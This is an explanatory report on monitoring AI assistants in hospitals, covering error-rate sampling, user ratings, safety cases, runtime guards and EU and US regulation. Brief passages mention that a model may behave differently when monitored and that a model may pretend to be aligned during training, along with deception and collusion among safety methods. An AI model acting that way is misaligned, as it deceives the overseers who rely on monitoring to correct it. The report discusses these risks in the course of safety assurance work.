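The sample catches a tripling in the rate of faulty drafts almost at once and has a 73% chance of catching a doubling within four weeks. A rise to 3% takes about three months to detect, during which the assistant writes about 170 more faulty drafts than usual. A second trigger, such as eight weeks in a row with more than four faulty drafts, helps catch slow rises. If the rate hasn't changed, any given eight-week run has only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of setting off this trigger.

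Larger samples can detect smaller changes, but halving the change roughly quadruples the sample needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a single sample, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the pharmacists would need to read about 390 drafts for a rise from 2% to 4%, 1,400 for a rise to 3%, and 5,200 for a rise to 2.5%. Detecting a rise to 3% within one week would therefore mean reading every draft. For a serious error that normally affects one draft in a thousand, detecting a doubling takes about 8,000 drafts, or nearly six weeks of complete review. Fixed tests full of such cases are a better way to watch for rare errors.

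The reviewers can change too. If the pharmacists become stricter, the count will rise even though the drafts are no worse. Mixing in a few drafts that they scored months earlier would reveal this.

The hospital should decide in advance what staff will do when each trigger is reached. After ten faulty drafts, they might restore the previous model, prompt or document index, whichever changed last. This works only if that change caused the problem and the old version is still available, which isn't guaranteed when the hospital rents its model. Otherwise the hospital has to switch to a fallback, such as the ordinary renewal queue. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on a model may lose the skills they need when it goes offline, and recommend that they regularly practise important tasks without it. They also say that the thresholds and the frequency of checks for language models still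 need to be worked out, with help from statistical quality control.

### Grouping applications by shared abilities

Reviewing 200 drafts a week for one application is a lot of work, and most hospitals have several applications. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that US hospitals using generative AI in 2025 reported an average of about four uses from a list of eight.

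Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups applications that use the same model for the same kind of work, such as summarising, translating or extracting data. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded consultations and prepare discharge instructions for patients. All three applications occasionally omit information, but too rarely for the problem to stand out in any one of them. Pooling the reports shows that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens the inputs for all three.

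Pooling can detect a change that control charts for individual applications miss. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs a week from each of three applications, the normal error rate is 2%, and each application has eight errors in the same week. None of them reaches its own limit of ten, but together they have 24 errors in 600 outputs, which exceeds the pooled limit of 22.3.

Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only one application, such as a template that drops the follow-up date from discharge instructions. If discharge instructions have 12 errors and the other two applications have their usual four each, the total of 20 raises no alarm, although the chart for discharge instructions alone would. Pooling also counts all errors equally, though an omission in a discharge instruction may matter more than one in a note that a physician will edit.

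| Problem | Monitoring each application | Monitoring each shared ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model handles long inputs slightly worse everywhere | Likely to miss it, or find it late | Likely to find it |
| One application has a faulty prompt or document index | Likely to find it | May miss it among the good results |
| Staff use a private prompt they never reported | Misses it | Misses it |

The two methods can use the same reviews, so a hospital can keep both sets of charts with little extra work, though more charts bring more false alarms. Kellogg and colleagues favour pooling because monitoring every task separately becomes impractical as the tasks multiply and can miss weaknesses that the tasks share. They accept that very high-risk applications will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight. They report no trial of pooling, and their list of abilities is unfinished.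 For now, the case for pooling depends on the statistics and on the plausible assumption that applications built on one model share some of its weaknesses.

They also suggest that language models screen outputs often and people review the flagged cases. That saves labour, but the hospital would still have to check the unflagged outputs for problems the screening model missed.

### What users report, and what they leave out

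Ratings from physicians who already read the drafts may be easier to collect than separate expert reviews, but too sparse to replace them. In the Brussels hospital's one-month pilot in 2025, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 18 of them used it daily. They could rate any answer, choose a reason and add a comment. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively.

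The ratings were useful for finding particular faults. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating, and one comment was traced to pathology results that the hospital had indexed incorrectly. The ratings were much less useful for counting errors. The only statement reported as invented, that the team was considering palliative care, was true but missing from the record. One physician rated an answer positively but commented that it had failed to transcribe a surgical protocol accurately.

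After the pilot, the hospital opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers. About four ratings a week were negative, far too few to show a modest decline in quality. Complaints could also fall because people had stopped reporting problems. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to sample conversations systematically and use secondary models to look for unsafe answers. They did not measure clinical outcomes or the assistant's true error rate.

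The logs also recorded a change in use. In the pilot, 25% of conversations were about possible diagnoses. Across the hospital, 11% were for clinical decision support, while note writing rose from 15% to 21%. The categories differ slightly and the wider group included nurses and students, so individual physicians may not have changed their habits. Either way, a test set built from the pilot's conversations would have contained too many diagnostic questions and too few notes to represent hospital-wide use.

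In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tried to get more out of sparse ratings by predicting which answers users would reject. They studied an assistant built into the patient records of an academic medical centre. Of 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, only 1,196 had a thumbs up or down. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete records and security tests, the researchers had 878 left.

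Their predictor, a simple statistical model called logistic regression, estimates the risk of a thumbs down before the assistant answers. It uses the text of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models will reply. The researchers trained it on the first eight weeks, chose its settings on the next four, and tested it on the following 19. After testing on each week, they added that week's ratings to the training data.

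The test period had 427 rated questions, and users rejected the answers to 168 of them. The predictor assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen question with a rejected answer than to one with an accepted answer about 72% of the time (an AUROC of 0.719, where guessing scores 0.5). Using only the question's text, it did so about 62% of the time. The table shows three of the possible alarm settings.

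| Setting | Questions flagged | Rejections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 25 | 22 of 168 | 3 |
| Balanced | 263 | 138 of 168 | 125 |
| Few misses | 415 | 167 of 168 | 248 |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the last setting to trigger extra checks and highlight that it catches 99% of rejections. But it flags 97% of all questions, so it would spare a hospital few checks. The first setting is right 88% of the time but misses seven out of eight rejections. The predictor may be more useful for choosing answers for experts to review, alongside a random sample.

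A rejection is also a poor measure of error. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing details, and may have expected more. At those rates, a department where physicians gave a fifth of the ratings and nurse practitioners gave the rest would reject 20% of answers. If physicians' share grew to half, the figure would rise to 46% even if the assistant had not changed. A hospital that tracks rejections should therefore chart each profession separately. The charts would still leave out staff who never rate answers, and at this centre residents used the assistant often but seldom rated it.

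### Six kinds of monitoring

Accuracy is not the only thing that can change. Rao and colleagues sorted statements from their workshops and literature review into six categories of monitoring. The workshops took place in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people. The review covered 87 papers released up to June 2025. For each category, the table adds a hospital question and gives one problem from the workshops or papers.

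| Category | A question for the hospital | A problem practitioners named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the drafts as accurate as they were in spring? | Correct answers to compare with are scarce, late or expensive |
| Operational | Does the assistant stay available and fast? | Staff time and other indirect costs go uncounted |
| Human factors | Do physicians still read drafts before signing? | People ignore feedback requests unless they are unhappy |
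| Security | Are more messages trying to redirect the assistant? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does the way staff use it still fit the rules? | Policies keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of patients get worse service? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one case |

Some problems were common to all six categories. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that monitoring was expensive and needed experts who were hard to hire. Several described commercial pressure to release products quickly. Some did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly.

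Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the papers, while security took up a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The counts depend on who attended and which papers the team selected, so they point to concerns to investigate but do not measure how common each problem is.

Workshop participants also did not settle how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the hospital assistant, the arithmetic above suggests that the answer depends on the method. Fixed tests are easy to repeat and can run after every change, while expert review can detect only changes that are large or last several weeks.

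### How many hospitals monitor their AI

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey by the American Hospital Association. Among US hospitals that used machine learning or other predictive models, such as software that estimates the risk of sepsis, 58.1% monitored them after introducing them in 2024. This figure is often quoted, but it does not cover language models.

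*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief on the same survey, reports that 58% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after introducing them. Another 20% did so for some or a few, for a total of 79% after rounding, and 18% did not know. Since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, those that monitored all or most of their models made up about 41% of all hospitals. The hospitals reported their own practices, about half of those invited responded, and a single check after launch could count as monitoring.

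A later paper describes this finding differently from its source. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) presents 58.1% as a share of a national sample of US hospitals and adds that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. It cites Huang and colleagues for both statements, but the main text of that study does not discuss drift detection.

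The 2024 rate appears to be the latest national one, and hospitals' use of AI has changed a great deal since. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024. In the 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% did, or 61% counting only tools integrated with the patient record. Their study measured adoption, suppliers and uses, but not monitoring. In the earlier survey, hospitals that thoroughly evaluated their predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already, which gives some reason for concern about the first adopters.

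## From monitoring to a justified claim of safety

No measurement described so far, such as a miss rate or a compliance score, is enough by itself to show that patients are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides such a case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment. The argument connects the evidence to the claims in steps. Each step supports one claim with smaller claims or with evidence, and together the steps support a single claim at the top.

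### A safety case for the hospital assistant

The top claim has to be specific enough to turn out false. The hospital's claim might be: "When physicians at this clinic use the assistant, with this model version, to renew blood-pressure drugs, fewer than one draft in 100,000 reaches a patient with an error that could seriously harm her." A draft means the renewal and the reply together. If a second clinic starts using the assistant for insulin, the case does not cover that use.

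The hospital then lists the hazards, for instance with STPA, and matches each one to a control.

| Hazard | Main control | Evidence | Remaining doubt | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of a drug the patient is allergic to | The client refuses a renewal without a clear allergy check | Inspection of the code; tests on labelled traces | The allergy may appear only in a scanned letter | Before the renewal enters the queue |
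| Renewal for the wrong patient | The client takes the patient's identity from the open chart | Inspection of the code | The physician may have opened the wrong chart | Before the renewal enters the queue |
| Reply ignores a symptom | A language model judges the draft; the physician reads it | Planted errors; expert review of real drafts | Both may miss the same drafts | Before the reply goes out, if either notices |
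| A refused renewal leaves the patient without tablets | Urgent cases go to a pharmacist the same day | Records of how long follow-up takes | The pharmacists may be overloaded | Before the tablets run out, if someone is free |
| Drafts get worse over several months | Weekly review and a control chart | Calculated detection times | Small rises take months to detect | After some patients have received faulty drafts |

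In the first row, the claim that no renewal enters the queue without a clear allergy check depends on runtime monitoring, and the hospital can inspect the code that enforces this rule. The control chart in the last row counts faulty drafts after physicians have sent them, so it can limit how long a problem lasts but cannot support a claim that those drafts were harmless.

The fourth hazard exists only because of the control in the first row. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about adding a fire suppression system, which reduces one hazard but means engineers have to consider what happens if the system fails.

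Monitoring that comes too late to protect one patient can still test the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are runtime checks on the smaller claims that support the main safety claim. For example, the claim that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians may rest on a smaller claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car keeps breaking this limit, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet breaks it unusually often, the design or the safety case may be at fault, even though nobody has been hurt.

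The hospital could track how often the client refuses a renewal because the allergy check is missing. Each refusal protects a patient, but a jump from five refusals a week to fifty would mean that the safety case had not accounted for some change.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose pharmacists review n drafts and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the drafts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

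(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this formula to a hospital that produces 1,400 drafts a week and reviews all of them.

| Claimed error rate | Drafts needed with no serious errors | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 41 years |

A hospital that rents its model may not be able to use the same version for four years. If the supplier retires each version after 18 months, as Microsoft normally does, the hospital will have produced about 109,000 drafts with that version. Even if none of them failed, the hospital could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 36,000.

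The formula also assumes that the drafts are a random sample of real use, that the system does not change, and that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 80% of serious errors, the bound rises by a quarter. Finding one serious error among the n drafts raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the usual benchmarks for AI systems are not statistically valid tests.

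Aircraft engineers face a much harder version of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also examine how the system works. If their only evidence is n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. If they were already 95% confident that the design contained no faults, the same n hours would justify expecting about 10n more hours without a failure. They can then allow limited use, add its failure-free hours to the evidence, and gradually extend that use.

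The hospital could also start with one clinic and expand, but the initial confidence has to come from understanding the design. Nobody understands a large language model well enough to be 95% sure that it has no dangerous faults, whereas a programmer can be that sure about a few dozen lines of code that check for allergies. Inspection and testing together can therefore support a much stronger claim about the code than about the model.

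### Guarding a component that nobody can vouch for

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety argument should depend on the model as little as possible. In their "dependability perspective", developers treat the AI component as untrusted and surround it with guards, at least some of which are simple enough to verify by ordinary engineering. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through training and testing. They accept that most real systems will combine the two.

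Nuclear power plants already have layers of this kind. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If conditions approach a limit, a second system intervenes but keeps the plant running. If they cross a safety limit, a third system shuts the plant down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The second system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

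The hospital can arrange its controls on renewals in the same way. The model proposes a renewal, a language model acting as judge sends doubtful ones back, and ordinary code refuses any that break a fixed rule. The judge reduces the number of refusals that staff have to handle, but the safety case relies only on the code, so the hospital does not need to prove how accurate the judge is.

This works only if the guard can get its information without relying on AI. A conventional navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace. A self-driving car is harder to guard because it normally uses machine learning to locate pedestrians. If that software misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on its output will miss the pedestrian too.

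The allergy rule avoids this problem as long as it reads a structured allergy list. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that looks for allergies in scanned letters. If the client relied on that model alone, the rule would no longer be an assured check. But if the client refuses a renewal when either the list or the model shows an allergy, the original claim about the list still holds, because the model's mistakes can only add unnecessary refusals.

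Adding a second, differently built AI system is less convincing as proof. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm this independence, because confirming it has the same limits as testing for very rare failures. Some situations are also hard for every system. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use diverse AI systems mainly to reduce how often the assured guard has to act.

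### Why a robot arm is easier to guard than a reply

The simplex design applies the same idea to machines that move. It has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. The switch has to hand over control while the simpler controller can still keep the machine safe. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe this arrangement as "runtime assurance" in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*.

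For a robot arm, engineers can calculate when to switch from the AI software to the trusted controller. In an invented example, the AI software moves the arm at 1 metre per second, and the trusted controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. If the switch takes 0.05 seconds to react, the arm travels 5 centimetres before it starts braking and another 10 while it stops. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in the same quarter of a second. The switch therefore has to trigger the brakes whenever the worker is within 55 centimetres. The safety argument depends on the sensor, the switch and the brakes, whatever the AI software does.

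The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a related architecture for the industrial company Hitachi. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered its workspace. The arm's planning software had learned by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee safe movements. The researchers surrounded the software with an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of measures that protect, monitor and check it while it runs. The project lasted from August 2024 to March 2025, according to the institute's German account, *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026).

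The researchers ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure increased the share that the robot completed safely, and the full set did better than any single measure. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planning software would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but its summary gives no figures for safety or for completed tasks. Even 10,000 scenarios without an accident would only support a claim of at most about 3 accidents in 10,000, and only for situations like the simulated ones. A stronger claim would have to rest on the design of the envelope.

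A reply to a patient has no equivalent of the 55 centimetres. To detect a sentence that would falsely reassure her, the switch would need a language model or a clinician to interpret both the sentence and her condition. The fallback is also weaker, because stopping a robot arm is usually safe, but a fixed reply could be dangerous for a patient with swollen lips.

Ramnauth and colleagues try to apply the robotics approach to conversation with a framework called Grounded Observer. One model proposes a reply, and a separate observer scores it before the user sees it. A rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user is frustrated, with a tolerance of 0.05, so a reply that scores 0.47 passes, while one that scores 0.21 goes back to the model. After a limited number of attempts, the system can use a prepared reply instead.

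The researchers have used the framework for small talk, helping autistic adults practise conversation at home, and calming pupils in schools. In the small-talk study, a model with only written instructions gradually drifted into giving information and help nobody asked for, and the observer reduced this drift.

Ramnauth and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee, because the scores are estimates and social norms are hard to define precisely. Looking ahead is also harder than with a robot arm, whose braking distance engineers can calculate from physics. In one of their examples, a user tells a support agent that nobody would care if he disappeared, and the agent sympathetically suggests getting some rest. The reply sounds harmless, but the conversation may be moving towards a crisis. The researchers suggest checking for this by having a model simulate the user's likely next messages, so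 the forecast depends on another model's uncertain prediction.

The hospital can make the problem easier by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus with its own track, which does not need to recognise other traffic. Similarly, the assistant could choose from 40 replies that pharmacists had approved, with ordinary code filling in the drug and the date. Patients would get less personal replies, and the assistant could still choose the wrong one. But pharmacists could test 40 replies much more thoroughly than unlimited text.

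### When the model and the monitor fail together

If the hospital keeps free text, its safety case depends on a monitor that nobody can fully verify. Before the physician reads the draft, the remaining risk is

chance of an unsafe draft × chance that the monitor misses it, given that it is unsafe

If 1 draft in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe drafts, 1 in every 100,000 drafts is unsafe and undetected. If the monitor misses 20% of the failures that actually occur, this rises to 1 in 5,000. At 1,400 drafts a week, the monitor would then miss one unsafe draft about every three and a half weeks instead of one every 16 months.

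A monitor can easily have a 1% miss rate in tests and a 20% miss rate in use. Suppose it misses 0.5% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones. Its overall miss rate is about 1% on a test set where 1% of the errors are subtle, but about 20% in use if 40% of the model's real errors are subtle. Real errors may well be subtler than those planted in a test set, because a confusing record that causes the model to make an error may also cause the monitor to miss it.

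The hospital would need about 300 real unsafe drafts, all caught by the monitor, to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of them. If 1 draft in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting that many would take about four years, and reviewers would have to find them without relying on the monitor. If the monitor misses 20% of unsafe drafts, physicians would have to catch 95% of the ones it misses to meet the target of 1 in 100,000. In the first Penda study, clinicians stopped only 42% of the harmful advice.

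Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the same problem for methods of training and designing safe models. They imagine ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the methods always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is 10%, the same as for a single method.

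They then compare seven methods with seven conditions that might make a method fail. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities grow very large or increase suddenly.
- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in training.
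- Training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Other pairs of methods have fewer weaknesses in common. For example, one method has two models argue in front of a judge, and another adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find that only the last of the five conditions clearly threatens both.

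Dung and Mai based these ratings on reasoning, not experiments, and call them exploratory. Some are also inconsistent. Their text suggests that one method, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both. The analysis leaves out runtime monitors, so it does not show how often a hospital's controls would fail together.

A hospital can still borrow the method by listing the conditions under which each of its own controls would fail. For example, a very long patient record might cause the model to miss a cough, the judge to miss the omission, and a hurried physician to skim the draft, but it would not affect a rule that checks the allergy list. This comparison may favour a control that performs worse in tests. In the example above, a monitor that misses 5% of every kind of error would let an error through in 1 of every 20,000 drafts,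 a quarter as many as the monitor that misses 1% in tests and 20% in use.

### Does a safe agent need three layers?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety checks confined to a single layer can never be enough for an agent. Each of its three layers has a contract, which guarantees that if the layer's input meets a stated assumption, its output has a stated property with at least a certain probability. That property is the assumption that the next layer needs.

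Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, and rejects a route that would take the robot through a bathroom with its camera on. The operational layer checks current conditions and blocks a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, for example by limiting the arm's force when it hands over a glass.

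The argument that all three are necessary rests on three assumptions:

1. The system must check that a plan is permitted before it observes its surroundings or starts to act, because it may be unable to undo its actions.
2. Whether conditions are suitable depends on observations that the system can make only at the time.
3. Whether a movement is safe depends on how it unfolds, which nobody can know in advance.

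Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either violates one of these assumptions or hides the three stages inside one component. They say the poor scores of 16 agents on a safety benchmark, which Dantas and colleagues also cite, are consistent with their argument but do not prove it. The benchmark did not compare one layer with three.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests, because the argument mainly rules out relying on one check at one moment. In an appendix, Bensalem and colleagues say they do not claim that certification with a single layer is logically impossible. They count a single program that runs three checks at different times as a hidden version of their architecture. They argue, reasonably, that separating the checks lets auditors measure each one.

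Even that conclusion depends on the task. Just before the hospital's client queues a renewal, it has the physician's request, the prescribing rules, the allergy list and the latest blood tests. One check at that point could test whether the renewal is permitted and whether it suits the patient's current condition. The first assumption rules this out because the assistant has already read the record. That restriction makes sense for a robot that might roll into the wrong room, but reading a medication list does not normally injure anyone. The hospital would still need an earlier check that the physician may see this patient's record, since unauthorised access is itself a harm.

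The third layer also fits the hospital less well, because a renewal has no continuous movement to control. A check after the renewal leaves the queue is still useful, because something can go wrong later, such as the pharmacy receiving the order twice. The hospital can work out how many checks each task needs, perhaps two for one and five for another, by asking when the facts behind each safety claim first become available.

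Bensalem and colleagues also give formulas for the safety of the whole system. Let U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Then

P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

Neither formula requires the layers to fail independently. With illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the first gives a minimum of 0.77. If the earlier checks make the later layers more reliable, at 0.94 and 0.96, the second gives 0.857.

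These layers do not back each other up. The system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold, so their failure rates can add up, unlike those of Dung and Mai's ten methods. To be sure of meeting a target of 1 failure in 100,000 with the first formula, the hospital would have to keep the sum of the three failure rates below that target.

Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It takes the first formula and adds the chance of each pair of layers failing together. Bensalem and colleagues present the result, 0.830, as a lower bound, but their own exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826. The formula gives an upper bound because it doesn't subtract the chance that all three layers fail together. The exact value also conflicts with the 0.857 from the second formula, so the illustrative inputs cannot all describe the same system. The minimum of 0.77 is unaffected.

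Getting real probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Each step in an agent's trace depends on earlier steps, so a thousand steps provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests. Layers that use the same language model may fail together. If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital has to estimate the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present the formulas as a target for certification, since nobody can yet use them to certify a real system.

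## What the rules for critical sectors require of operators

A hospital may write a full safety case for its assistant, but the law may require something narrower, such as keeping six months of logs or reporting an incident within 15 days. Regulators can penalise organisations that break binding requirements, while official advice carries no penalty of its own. The European Union has the most detailed binding rules for AI in critical sectors, though most of them do not apply yet. American hospitals, banks and utilities work mainly under laws that predate language models, supplemented by newer advice.

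### Six articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its heaviest duties, those for "high-risk" systems, between a provider and a deployer. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. For the hospital assistant, the provider is the application builder, and the company that trained the model is the provider only if it also built the assistant. A hospital that builds its own assistant is both provider and deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also binds providers based outside the EU if they sell in the EU.

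| Article | Who bears the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider, which may leave some measures to the deployer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
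| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days |

Article 12 states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and supporting later monitoring. It lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A hospital's logs could therefore plausibly comply without recording the prompt version or each monitor's result. The six-month minimum for keeping logs could also be too short for problems that emerge slowly, like the late follow-ups in Ojewale and colleagues' scenario.

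Article 14 requires systems to be designed to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A system whose overseers let most of the harmful advice through, as clinicians did in the first Penda study, might still comply.

Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to think the assistant presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

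- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The 15-day reporting limit in Article 73 falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, most reports go through device law instead, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Near misses fall outside the definition of a serious incident. If a pharmacist catches a dangerous prescription renewal, nobody has to report it, even if the same fault would have injured the next patient.

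### When the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | New start date |
|---|---|---|
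| Uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, emergency triage, decisions on public benefits, safety components of the electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | Medical software that needs an outside safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The hospital assistant would probably fall in the second row, because EU device law normally requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. An assistant that only books meeting rooms would fall in neither row.

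The postponement covers Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. It does not list Articles 72 and 73, which are in a later chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But these two articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are also postponed. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably have little practical force before December 2027. The European Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans is 2 September 2027, which fits this reading.

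Many systems will remain exempt even after these dates. A system already on the market when its rules start must comply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that launched an assistant in July 2028 could therefore run it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. How long these exemptions last will depend largely on whether a forced switch to a new model version counts as a significant change.

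The Commission may also relax some duties for products already covered by a sector law that gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those duties. It may relax duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so a medical software builder could have fewer logging and oversight duties. It cannot relax the hospital's duties under Article 26, or the monitoring and incident reporting duties under Articles 72 and 73.

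### What the model's supplier owes the builder

A builder cannot meet these duties without help from the company that trained the model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

The 2026 amendments also address customers who turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general office assistant to prepare prescriptions. The customer then becomes the provider, and the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Breaches of these duties can now lead to fines.

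The original provider can avoid the second duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable for a company that never intended its product for hospitals, but a supplier could also put the statement in its standard terms and keep selling to hospitals. A hospital should check for such a clause before it adapts a product, because it may take on all the provider's duties without any right to the documentation.

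Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But under the amended Act, national authorities supervise most systems in hospitals, banks and utilities. Reports about an injured patient and reports about the model may therefore be held by different authorities.

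### Medical devices and clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) both consider the software's purpose first, whatever technology it uses.

US law excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation. The exclusion might cover an assistant that shows a physician its sources and waits for a signature, but it would not cover one that advises patients directly.

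The exclusion thus depends on what the physician is able to review, so the software may still be outside device law even if a hospital's physicians sign most drafts within seconds. When physicians review so little, the hospital's own monitoring becomes patients' main protection.

If the assistant is a medical device, its manufacturer must report, normally within 30 days, any death, serious injury, or malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. A hospital must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. It does not have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, so the manufacturer may never learn of them.

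In their review of 22 studies, Conteh and colleagues describe separate roles for other US agencies in certifying health records software, setting conditions for Medicare payment, protecting privacy and policing deceptive claims. No single agency follows a system from approval through years of use. The review lists monitoring after release as one of four main gaps, along with fairness, accountability and the uneven capacity of hospitals to govern AI.

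The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan suits a scheduled update that the manufacturer can test, but it is harder to write when another company controls the model and has not yet built the replacement.

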